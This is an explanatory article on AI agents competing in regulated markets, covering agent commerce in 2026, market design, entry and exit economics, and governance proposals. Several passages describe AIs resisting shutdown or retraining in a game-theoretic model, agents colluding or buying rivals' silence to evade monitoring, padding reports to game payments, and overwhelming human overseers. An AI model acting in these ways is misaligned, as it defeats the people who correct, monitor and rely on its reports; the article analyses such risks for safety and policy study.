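# Regulated competition among AI agents: market rules, entry, failure and replacement

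## What it means for AI agents to compete in a market

In regulated competition among AI agents, AI systems compete for work, customers or resources under rules that none of them can change. This is modeled on ordinary commerce, where firms undercut one another, win contracts, lose money and close, while courts and regulators keep the rules stable. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have begun to ask whether the same approach can govern software that bids, buys and sells, and what should happen when such software runs out of money and is replaced.

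An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can take actions such as bidding, buying or signing an agreement. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, use "principal" broadly, to cover both a shopper who sends out a buying agent and the shop whose own agent responds to it. The market operator runs the market in which agents trade and applies its rules.

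Researchers still disagree about what separates an agent from a chatbot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent products and included only systems that met four criteria. The system had to work with little oversight. It had to break a broad objective, such as making money, into smaller steps, which in practice meant using a software tool at least three times without help. It needed write access to a computer, so that it could change something outside the conversation. It also had to be general enough to handle vague instructions and new tasks.

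AI agents can do a wider range of tasks than pricing programs. Hadfield and Koh recount in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that petrol stations in Germany adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, and that similar programs set prices on digital platforms. A simple pricing program takes in rivals' prices and outputs a price. It cannot drop a bad supplier, rewrite an advertisement or move into another trade. An agent might be told only to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, and work out the purchases and contracts for itself. Hadfield and Koh compare such loose instructions to incomplete contracts, because nobody can write down everything the principal wants, so nobody can be sure what the agent is optimising.

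One simulation gives a rough measure of the difference. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) had eight language models bid for jobs on a simulated gig platform, AI-Work, against two fixed-rule programs, one that always bid 90% of the client's posted budget and one that always bid 80%. Over 100 rounds, seven of the eight models earned more than either program. The eighth, Llama 4 Maverick, earned less than both, apparently because it did not bid and train consistently. A formula generated the quality of the finished work, so the result reflects skill at bidding and investing in training, not skill at the job itself.

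### What agents can buy, sell and sign in late 2026

In consumer shopping, an agent fills the basket and a human usually approves the payment. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for its personal agents, called dots. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves with a face or fingerprint check, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits in advance so that agents could buy more freely within them, as Perez reports in *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you*. Walmart already lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). Agents may also come to buy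 their own inputs. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, could eventually pay for extra computing and access to other programs, within limits set by the user, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

Agents also sell services to one another. In mid-2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace called OKX AI to developers, after a trial with 50 providers. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents* describes a platform where agents hire one another and pay in stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers tie their value to a currency such as the dollar. CertiK, for example, sells agents a security check on a crypto wallet or token before they make a transaction.

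An agent's signature is weaker than its payment. Agents have no legal personhood, and any authority they have comes from a human or an organisation, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung explain in *AI Identity* (2026). Under the ordinary law of agency, which covers people who act for others, principals are responsible only for what their agents do within their actual or apparent authority. Hadfield and Koh doubt that this law will cover software given instructions as general as "go make $1 million", and they expect new rules to be needed.

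Many people have such agents, but little money moves through them so far. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set up Muse, Meta's personal agent, and about a quarter of them use it on any given day, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). The research firm eMarketer forecasts that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from end to end in 2026, according to Digiday. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said the business was in its early days, with volumes that rise every week but are not yet significant, as reported in The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026). Amazon, Delta and United ban purchases by agents, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

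### A market for code review

Consider a market in which agents bid to review computer code. Before a company releases a change to its software, someone has to read the change and look for errors. The company posts the job with a budget, agents name their prices, and the market operator picks a winner, holds the payment and checks the result. AI-Work follows much the same plan, and its scoring rule shows how an operator can weigh price against past record. Leaving out a random term that stands for clients' tastes, the basic version is

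score = reputation^0.6 × (budget ÷ bid)^0.4

where reputation runs from 0 to 1. On a $50 job, an agent with a reputation of 0.8 that bids $40 scores about 0.96. A rival with a reputation of 0.6 scores 0.90 with a bid of $30, and would have to go below $26 to win.

In this imaginary market, a small firm builds a reviewer on a rented model and registers it. The operator tests it on code with known faults and takes a deposit that the agent loses if it breaks the rules. The agent wins its first job with a bid of $40. It delivers a list of defects, the operator confirms them, and the agent receives $40 and pays $15 for computing. Some months later, rivals switch to a cheaper model and bid $12. The agent matches them and loses $3 on every review until its balance drops below zero, which counts as insolvency in most simulations. The operator closes the account and admits a successor, perhaps an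 altered copy of the reviewer that has been winning. Economists call growth through this sort of displacement creative destruction.

OKX AI already has several of these parts. It runs separate markets for tasks and services, releases payment once the work is verified, records each agent's activity under a blockchain identity, and leaves disputes to a network of evaluators, according to JawaPos' *Marketplace AI Berbasis Blockchain Mulai Bermunculan, Agen Otonom Kini Bisa Saling Bertransaksi* (2026).

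### Model, agent and firm

A model, a deployed agent and a firm can each enter or leave a market without the others. The model is a large set of numerical weights produced by training. The deployed agent is a model together with instructions, tools and an account. The firm is the legal person that puts the agent on the market and is liable for its debts. The reviewer that failed was a deployed agent. Its model did not fail, and the firm behind it may well have survived.

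| | How it enters | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A developer trains and releases it | The developer withdraws it, or better models draw its users away; every agent built on it has to switch or stop |
| Deployed agent | A firm or person configures it and an operator admits it | Its balance falls below zero, or the operator shuts it out; the model carries on in other agents |
| Firm | Its founders register it and take on customers | It cannot pay its creditors and bankruptcy law applies; a buyer may keep its agents running |

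Otsuka and colleagues add the running instance, a single execution of an agent on a particular machine. Instances start and stop all day, and the end of one is not a business failure.

Some firms, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train their own models, while others, such as Harvey and Sierra, build agents on other companies' models. Shahidi and colleagues point out that training has high fixed costs, whereas the cost of running an agent depends mostly on use. A firm that rents its model can therefore enter and leave the market cheaply. Von Thun's opinion piece *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* argues that people can switch models easily but will find it much harder to leave an agent that knows their preferences and has access to their email and bank.

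In practice, the boundaries of an agent can be hard to find. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who lets an agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' models. Three months later, federal investigators arrive because some part of the swarm had used a defence contractor's network, and by then several of the agents involved no longer exist. As a remedy, the article proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and make contracts, and every act on its behalf would need a digital certificate. It would "die" when its money and computing ran out, so the agent and the firm would fail together.

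### Rules that no competitor can change

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that chooses rules so that self-interested participants produce a wanted result. If the operator of the code-review market pays agents for each defect they report, an agent can earn most by reporting trivial or imaginary ones. If the operator pays only for defects that the client's engineers confirm, agents no longer profit from padding their reports, although they may still neglect subtle faults that take long to find. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make some demanding designs practical. Their example is deferred acceptance, a procedure from 1962 in which participants rank their possible partners and are matched so that no two would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Few people will rank thousands of options, but an agent could do it from a description of what its principal likes.

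Industrial organisation is the study of how firms compete, including how many firms a market can support, what keeps newcomers out, and when sellers can hold prices above cost. One of its oldest questions is why a single big firm does not end up producing everything. Hadfield and Koh ask this again for AI agents, because many of the usual answers rest on human limits that software may not share, such as slow communication and a dislike of work.

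Regulated competition draws on both fields. A reviewer may drive its rivals out of business by being cheaper or better, and the operator will not rescue them. The reviewer may not win by faking its record, opening a second account under a false name or rewriting the scoring formula. None of this is specific to software. Hadfield and Koh observe that all voluntary trade depends on property, contract and agency law, which people developed for human traders.

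In a demonstration in Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), the traders cannot change the binding rules. A traveller's agent negotiates with the agent of a fictional hotel. The buyer's side sets the terms it will accept, the hotel submits a sealed bid, and an arbiter works out whether a deal is possible. The arbiter is ordinary code with fixed rules. A language model in its place might reveal a private price limit or concede more than its principal allowed. The traveller must still approve the deal before any money moves. An operator can go further and limit how much its market interacts with the human economy, an option that *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) discusses under the name "sandbox economies".

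All of this works best when the operator has no stake in who wins, but many do. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to supply their own agents, which may steer customers towards whatever suits the platform. For example, Perez reports that Amazon keeps outside agents off its site because it wants shoppers to use its own agent, Alexa.

### How agents differ from human firms

A human firm that wants to double its output has to hire and train people, but the owner of an AI agent can copy it. Shahidi and colleagues call the cost of copying negligible, and a single configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous instances. The best reviewer in the code-review market could therefore take over most of the jobs within a day.

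An agent also doesn't have to finish one job before it starts the next. Computing power limits it more than time does, so it can keep many negotiations open at once and start them very early. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027. In AI-Work, when agents could hold more jobs at a time, those with the best reputations took a disproportionate share, especially when the jobs were similar.

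Agents also have no living costs, which set a minimum for a human reviewer's fees. An agent's minimum fee depends on the price of computing, and the agent can charge even less if somebody else pays that bill. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that Muse needs significant computing power, and that a tenfold gain in cost efficiency, which Meta expects within a year, would let it become profitable once revenue grows. A rich principal can keep a loss-making agent in the market for years, and the agent's own balance is then a poor guide to whether it will leave.

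Rival agents often share a model. Nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Reviewers built on the same model may all overlook the same flaw, so a client who hires three of them for safety may get something closer to one opinion. Hadfield and Koh warn that such errors do not cancel out across an economy. They point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when markets lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse.

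Problems in a market are harder to catch when agents trade quickly. Tomašev and colleagues describe agents that transact at a scale and pace beyond direct human oversight. A price war among code-review agents could start and end overnight, before anyone at the operator noticed. The fingerprint check in ChatGPT Wallet keeps purchases to the pace at which a person can approve them, but pre-approved spending limits would let agents buy faster.

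## Proposals for governing AI agents through markets

Proposals to run software as a market go back to 1988. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) considered how to coordinate a complex system when no single part knows enough to direct the rest, a problem that computer scientists share with societies. In an economy, prices do this by combining many local decisions. They wanted prices to do the same inside computer systems, and called their approach "agoric", from *agora*, the Greek word for a meeting place and market.

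The competitors in an agoric system are objects, the self-contained units from which programmers build larger programs. An object charges other objects for its services, pays rent for the memory it occupies and bids for time on the processor. The system already stops one object from directly accessing another's data. That protection works as a property right, so the computer enforces the rules.

The main harm that agoric systems are meant to prevent is wasted computing power and memory. An object in such a system fails when nobody will pay for what it does, and it is then evicted from memory. In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) apply this rule to garbage, the programmers' term for data that stays in memory although nothing uses it any more. Garbage is hard to identify when objects refer only to one another in a loop, because each of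 them appears to be in use. If objects have to pay rent, the loop runs out of money because it has no outside customers, and it loses its memory.

### Brin's rival AIs

David Brin, a science-fiction writer who trained as a physicist, wants AI systems to compete so that they police one another, because he expects them to become too quick for humans to police. His 2023 WIRED essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, rejects three familiar pictures of the future: AI as the property of a few companies and governments, AI as a swarm of copies that spreads everywhere, and AI as a single all-powerful machine. He likens these to feudalism, chaos and despotism respectively. He prefers many separate AIs "of relatively equal competitive strength".

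Each of these AIs would have a registered name and a "soul kernel", a part of its identity stored in one particular machine. Most of the AI's work could happen elsewhere, but customers and rivals could query the kernel to check its identity. An AI that exposed a rival's misconduct would earn memory, processing power or access to physical resources, and lawmakers would not have to list every forbidden act in advance. Much of the enforcement would come from people and AIs refusing to deal with anything that lacked a valid kernel.

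An AI could lose its kernel through a court judgment or because the machine's owner disowned it. It would then have to find another trusted host, offer a revised version of itself or live as an outlaw. In a blog post, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), Brin also suggests that an AI that grows large and behaves well should be allowed to reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, to keep the contest fair.

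Brin's evidence is historical. Markets, science, democracy, courts and sport all set powerful people against one another, and he believes nothing else has ever restrained them. But sport and courts also have referees and judges. He accepts a reader's point that competitive games need rules and referees, yet he declines to say what a court for AIs would look like, so his proposal lacks a large part of its mechanism.

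### Sandbox economies

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, focuses more on the market as a whole than on the character of its members. It defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It classifies these economies by whether they were built deliberately or emerged on their own, and by their permeability, which is how much events in either the sandbox or the human economy can affect the other.

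| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A designed market with monitored links to ordinary money and goods | A sealed market for experiments |
| Spontaneous | Agents simply join the existing economy | Separation by accident, for instance because people and agents find it hard to transact |

*Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that, without a change of course, a vast, unplanned economy of AI agents will emerge that is permeable to the human economy. No single actor controls this permeability, because each company that connects an agent to a bank account opens the boundary a little more, and a company that holds back gains nothing unless others do too. The evidence from 2026 fits the prediction. ChatGPT Wallet pays with ordinary cards and the agents on OKX AI use stablecoins, so both are tied to ordinary money.

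One proposal is to give agents a separate currency. If two assistants are trying to book the same holiday flat for their users, one could give way in return for agent currency and spend it later on a request that matters more to its user. Humans would oversee the exchange of this currency into ordinary money, so a collapse in its value would have fewer ways to spread. Completely isolating the agent market would make it useless, because its purpose is to serve people outside it.

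The paper focuses mainly on containing a market-wide crash. A sandbox protects outsiders when agents fail, but it does little for a user whose agent is weaker than the others. More capable assistants tend to negotiate better deals, and constant rapid bargaining could widen the gap.

### General intelligence from a network of agents

Three months after that paper, several of the same researchers gave a more alarming reason to build such markets. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that humans routinely perform, might first emerge from a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They call this "patchwork AGI". To write a financial report, for example, one agent might hire a second to search for company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth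 to run the analysis. If enough agents combined in enough ways, the network could reach general ability without anyone having built or tested the whole. Most safety research assumes instead that one developer will build AGI and can test it before release.

The proposed defence has four layers. Market design sets the rules of trade. Baseline safety sets the standard that each agent must meet before it enters, such as reliable shutdown and resistance to manipulation. Monitoring and oversight look for dangers that the rules missed, including clusters of agents whose joint abilities suddenly jump. Regulation supplies liability, insurance and limits on concentrated power from outside the market. The market-design layer alone has ten components:

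| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Insulation | Sends data, code and payments through monitored gates |
| Incentive alignment | Rewards safe conduct and charges agents for harm to others |
| Transparency | Keeps a tamper-proof log of actions |
| Circuit breakers | Slow or halt activity when measures of risk jump |
| Identity | Ties each agent to a legal owner |
| Reputation and trust | Bases access on past conduct and on deposits |
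| Smart contracts | Release payment by program once the work meets the agreed terms |
| Roles and access controls | Give an agent only the permissions that its registered job needs |
| Environmental safety | Filters out hostile instructions planted in web pages and databases |
| Controls on runaway intelligence | Separate sub-markets and cap resources when abilities rise too fast |

An agent that breaches trust loses its credentials and its deposit, and investigators review its past transactions. An agent whose abilities increase sharply may be quarantined even if it has done nothing wrong. These sanctions address danger and misconduct, so they do not apply to an honest agent that merely loses money.

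The layers protect a market well only if they tend not to fail together, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. That may be hard to arrange because their plan uses AI systems to judge contracts and watch for trouble, and these systems may share a model with the agents they supervise. A single flaw could then affect a trading agent, the system that judges its work and the system that monitors both.

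Two of the paper's premises have quickly become dated. In December 2025 it reported that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours, and that no single model came close to the full range of human skills. Leading agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and one agent could handle the financial report that the paper splits among four. This weakens the case that general intelligence will appear in a network first. The argument from cost has held up better, because a cheap specialist can still be the sensible choice for a routine job. The paper's safeguards don't depend on the patchwork hypothesis, because it also recommends them for markets in which every agent is generally intelligent.

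### Rights that would turn conflict into trade

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote the proposal for algorithmic corporations, address conflict between AIs and humans in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They imagine AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours. Under present law, such an AI is property. Its owner has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. A human attack includes shutdown and retraining. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

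| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Whatever humans do, the AIs gain by attacking. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans do not. The same holds for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threats of punishment do not deter the AIs, because they already expect to be shut down.

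A right not to be deleted is an unreliable solution because whether it works depends on the payoffs. Suppose the right shifts some of the payoff from humans to AIs when humans exploit AIs that obey. The shift must exceed 1,000, or the AIs would rather attack, and stay below 2,000, or humans would no longer gain by exploiting them. With a shift of 1,500, the AIs obey and the peace holds. But if the payoff for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, the upper limit drops to 999 and no shift can work.

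Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time, and courts could enforce a bargain of that size. In their model, each trade between humans and AIs gives both sides a payoff of 3, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking.

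The result depends heavily on how patient the players are. The article leaves out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and holds that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only for very patient players. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before it, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. A player that discounts each trade by 0.1% can earn at most 3,000 and would do better to attack a peaceful partner. The payoffs are illustrative, so the exact threshold means little, but an AI that expects to be replaced next month has little reason to be patient.

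Even if trade never ends and neither side discounts future gains, mutual attack remains stable, because a side that expects an attack does best to strike first. Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak, because humans would then be giving something up to show that they intend to cooperate. Their evidence that trade promotes peace comes from research on people, who, unlike AIs, cannot copy themselves. Indian cities with a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

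Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. The article relies on comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone who is worse than you at a job can make sense if your time is worth more elsewhere. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the work better itself, but an AI short of energy might not, because people need energy too.

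The rights would come with duties. An AI could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence, and it would have no right to reproduce or to keep its affairs private. An AI that broke these rules could be fined or barred from certain markets, as a lawyer can be barred from practising. Business failure would be harder to handle, because a market operator could not simply delete an agent that had run out of money if the right to sue covers deliberate destruction.

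### Institutions for an agent economy

Hadfield and Koh list institutions that human markets have and agent markets lack, with the open questions about each. The first is legal identity. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or enforce a contract in court, and companies today must register before they can sue. AI agents have no equivalent. A government could require a human or company to answer for everything an agent does, but courts rarely hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. The government could instead make the agent a legal person, with assets that a court can seize. If the agent then failed, its creditors could collect only what it has, whereas under the first arrangement its owner would pay.

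Another gap is how to use records of past conduct, including whether an agent that breaks a contract by accident should be refused business for ever. Records help traders avoid cheats, and the fear of a bad one encourages honesty. Yet Hadfield and Koh cite models in which erasing some records improves the outcome, because it stops customers from concentrating on a few agents with long, favourable histories. Permanent records may therefore put newcomers at a disadvantage as well as cheats.

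Hadfield and Koh also suggest that agents may need licences to work in fields such as law and finance, and ask whether some agents are too dangerous to admit at all. Regulators would need access to information that AI companies now keep secret, much as drug inspectors can enter a factory. The harms to prevent range from broken contracts to agents that nobody can control. They leave open whether public bodies or private firms should enforce the rules.

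### Does rivalry restrain powerful agents?

Others besides Brin hope that AIs will keep one another in check. According to *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), the Foresight Institute book *Gaming the Future* predicts that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. *Friendlier AI through politics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarised Brin's vision of a political system shared by humans and diverse, imperfect AIs. One reader objected that the only political moves that could turn out well for humanity were those that prevented such a system.

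Brin is right that a fast agent needs a fast observer. Noticing misconduct is only half the job, though, because the observer must also gain more by reporting it than by keeping quiet. Suppose a code-review agent pads its reports and a rival notices. The operator pays $20 for a tip that it can confirm, but it manages to confirm only half of the true ones, so a tip is worth $10 on average. The cheat can buy the rival's silence for $12. If ten independent rivals have noticed, it has to pay all of them, and silence costs $120. Competition restrains the cheat when

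number of independent witnesses × chance of confirmation × reward > gain from cheating

Each of the main objections to rivalry attacks a different part of this inequality.

Rival agents may collude, which reduces the number of independent witnesses. Salib and Goldstein note that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best treated as one decision-maker, so ten copies of a single reviewer may amount to one witness. Agents may also have ways to collude that people lack. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical result in which programs that can read each other's code cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Brin questions the assumption that AIs would conspire and suspects that people are projecting their own ambitions onto machines. This is a fair reply to the claim that AIs will certainly conspire, but a safeguard has to work even if they only might. Tomašev and colleagues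 take the danger more seriously and would search transaction records for suspicious patterns, such as money that travels in a circle, and confiscate the deposits of agents that collude.

Humans may be unable to judge the contest, which lowers the chance that an accusation is confirmed. In his WIRED essay, Brin proposes that AIs watch one another because they can keep up with one another, but somebody still has to decide which accuser deserves the reward. If two AIs accuse each other of fraud in a negotiation of a million messages, no person can read all the evidence. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable system might deliberately overwhelm its human overseers. They propose trained, independent investigators, AI judges from independent bodies, and perhaps weaker AIs that supervise stronger ones, though they say this last method needs more research. For now, rivalry works best where a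 claim is hard to produce but easy to check, as when a reviewer points to a specific line of faulty code.

The rules may also wrongly assume that agents will stay roughly equal in power. A dominant agent gains more from cheating, can buy more silence, and may be able to punish those who report it. Brin proposes splitting large AIs, but an AI strong enough to need splitting may also be strong enough to refuse. He admits that some AIs will try to cheat, but hopes that higher minds will see the benefits of fair competition. Tomašev and colleagues would act sooner, by taxing excessive accumulation of computing power and adding inspections for agents that seek power. Salib and Goldstein's proposal can work between unequal parties, because comparative advantage lets them trade, but it requires AIs to have something to lose in a war. They concede that rights would not protect anyone from an AI that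 could defeat humanity without loss to itself.

Competition can also make agents less safe. Safety checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent may lose work to a careless one that charges less. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more, but they admit that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance. In a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh summarise, AI can produce either goods for people or more copies of itself. When buyers cannot perfectly distinguish sound machines from "mutants" that copy themselves too readily, the mutants take over in every stable outcome, and human consumption falls to zero.

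## The economics of entry, exit and creative destruction

In 1942 the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that capitalist economies grow mainly through creative destruction, in which new products and methods drive out old ones, along with the firms and jobs that depend on them. The idea stayed largely descriptive for the next 50 years, until economists put it into equations (VoxEU, 2025).

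### Selection without intention

A market can favour efficient firms even if nobody in it knows what makes a firm efficient. Alchian (1950) made this argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* as an alternative to the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. When the future is uncertain, every decision has a range of possible results, so a firm cannot simply pick the decision that will earn the most. But firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever the reasons for their decisions. A firm can survive without being good if it is better than its actual rivals.

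Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago and pick roads at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might take them for good planners. If the petrol moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route. Similarly, when wages rise and no firm adjusts its workforce, firms that already use less labour have lower costs, so more of them survive and the average firm ends up using less labour.

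This is useful in a market of AI agents because principals often cannot tell what their agents are optimising. The operator of the code-review market can let good reviewers prosper without understanding why they are good. Bad conduct can spread in the same way. If the market pays for every reported defect, it favours agents that happen to pad their reports, even if none of them set out to cheat.

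Survival is also weaker evidence of ability than it looks. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Likewise, if 10,000 code reviewers each have an even chance of making a profit in any month, about ten will do so ten months in a row by luck alone. A client who sees only those ten may think they are exceptional.

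Firms also copy whatever seems to have worked for others. Alchian treats imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, innovation as mutation, and profit as natural selection. Some innovation is accidental, as when a firm copies a rival badly and the mistake turns out to be an improvement.

### How firms learn whether to stay

Small firms grow faster than large ones and are more likely to fail. Jovanovic's *Selection and the Evolution of Industry* (1982) explains both facts by assuming that new firms do not know how efficient they are and find out by operating. Those that discover they are efficient grow, and the others shrink and leave the industry.

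Suppose a firm expects its new code reviewer to cost $20 a job, and gives that guess the same weight as one real job. Clients pay $25. The first job costs $36, so the firm raises its estimate to the average of 20 and 36, which is $28. The second costs $40, and the estimate rises to $32. The firm now expects to lose $7 on every job and will probably give up. If it had already done 99 jobs at $20 each, one $40 job would have raised its estimate only to about $20.20. Young firms therefore fail more often, because each new result changes their estimates more.

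In Jovanovic's model, entry and exit eventually stop because the surviving firms have learned how good they are. In real industries they continue, and *Entry, Exit, and firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium* (Hopenhayn, 1992) reports that more than 40% of manufacturing firms disappear over five years and new ones take their place. Hopenhayn's model keeps turnover going by letting each firm's productivity change at random, though a productive firm is likely to stay productive for a while.

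A newcomer in this model pays an entry cost that it can never recover, and only then learns how productive it is. After that it pays a fixed cost in every period that it stays. Its value is

value = this period's profit + discount factor × (expected value next period, or 0 if it leaves)

where the firm takes whichever option in the brackets is larger, and the discount factor makes later money count for less. Because productive firms have better prospects, there is a threshold of productivity below which firms leave. New firms keep entering until the expected value of entry equals its cost.

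Suppose entry to a market costs 12, and half of entrants earn 30 while the other half earn nothing. An entrant expects to earn 15, which is 3 more than the cost of entry, so more firms enter. Their competition pushes prices down until the successful half earn only 24. The expected earnings are then 12, and no other firm has a reason to enter. Entrants now break even on average, but a regulator who sees only the successful firms might take their doubled money as evidence of market power.

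A firm's decision to leave depends on its prospects as well as its latest results. Suppose a reviewer has a one-in-four chance each month of recovering, after which it would be worth 24, and loses 2 in any month it doesn't recover. Ignoring interest, staying for one more month is worth 0.25 × 24 − 0.75 × 2 = 4.5, so the reviewer stays. If the chance of recovery is only one in twenty, staying is worth 0.05 × 24 − 0.95 × 2 = −0.7, so it leaves. A simulation that removes agents as soon as their balance drops below zero ignores their prospects, so it may remove some that are worth keeping.

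Higher entry costs protect firms already in the market. If entry cost 14 instead of 12, newcomers would stay out until the successful half earned 28. Prices would be higher, and some weak incumbents could cover their fixed costs and stay. In Hopenhayn's model, a higher entry cost lowers the exit threshold, so firms last longer on average and fewer enter. Above a certain entry cost, entry and exit stop. An operator that demands tests and deposits from new agents has to weigh their benefits against the protection they give incumbents.

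### What an innovation is worth

Hopenhayn's firms become more or less productive by chance, whereas in Schumpeter's account firms improve by inventing things, and every inventor has to worry about being displaced by the next. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published a model of this problem in *Econometrica* in 1992. VoxEU credits them with showing how growth can continue even though innovators expect to be displaced.

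In the model, an innovator earns a profit until somebody else's better product takes over. The value of the innovation is

value = yearly profit ÷ (interest rate + replacement rate)

where the replacement rate is the average number of replacements a year. To see why, call the value V, the profit p, the interest rate r and the replacement rate m. An investor could put V in the bank and earn rV a year. The innovation instead brings in p a year, less an expected loss of mV because a replacement would wipe out its value. The two investments are equally attractive when rV = p − mV, which gives V = p ÷ (r + m).

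With a profit of 10 a year and an interest rate of 5%, the values are:

| Replacement rate per year | Average time until replacement | Value of the innovation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 200 |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 40 |
| 0.45 | About 2 years and 3 months | 20 |
| 2 | 6 months | About 4.9 |

Faster replacement brings in more rivals, but it can also remove the reason to invest. An innovation that costs 20 to develop is worth 40 if the replacement rate is 0.2, but far less than 20 if the rate is 2. The rate rises as more firms try to innovate. At 0.2, the high return draws more firms into research, so replacements come faster. Once the rate reaches 0.45, an innovation is worth only the 20 it costs, so research stops expanding and innovation continues at that pace.

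A market operator could upset this balance by making successful agents hand their methods to rivals every six months. Clients would have more good reviewers to choose from at first, but nobody would pay 20 to develop an improvement worth 4.9. An operator that wants fast renewal therefore needs innovation to be cheap, or has to reward it in some other way.

Innovation can increase the number of competitors and later reduce it. In *The life cycle of a competitive industry*, Jovanovic and Macdonald studied the US tyre industry, where the number of firms rose and then fell dramatically. In their model, a new opportunity to innovate draws firms in, and those that succeed then force out those that fail to keep up. A fall in the number of code-review agents could therefore be a normal stage in the life of the market, and would not by itself show that somebody had rigged it.

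### When too many firms enter

Free entry can waste resources, because a newcomer counts the customers it takes from rivals as a gain. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) calls this the business-stealing effect. Suppose a new reviewer pays $600 to set up and wins 100 jobs, each of which earns $10 more than it costs to do. It makes a profit of $400, but 90 of those jobs would have gone to other agents, which lose $900 between them. The market as a whole is $500 worse off, because the $600 set-up added only 10 jobs, which earn $100.

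The excess can be large. Mankiw and Whinston work out a case in which firms sell identical products, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and each firm chooses how much to sell. If the ideal number of firms is *N*, their equations imply that the number that actually enters is

(*N* + 1)^1.5 − 1

rounded down to a whole number. When three firms would be best, seven enter. When five would be best, thirteen enter, and when eight would be best, twenty-six do. The losses are smaller than these numbers might suggest: 7.8%, 5.2% and 3.8% of the total gains that the market could produce. A licence fee could reduce them by making entry more expensive.

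This argument holds only if prices stay above the cost of producing one more unit. If firms price at that cost, a rival loses no profit when an entrant takes a job from it, and free entry brings in the right number of firms. Variety can also reverse the result, so that too few firms enter. A reviewer that specialises in an obscure programming language may be worth far more to its clients than they pay for it, and since it cannot collect the difference, it may decide not to enter. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) shows that entry is also too low if newcomers increase their rivals' business. An agent might do this by attracting new clients to the whole marketplace.

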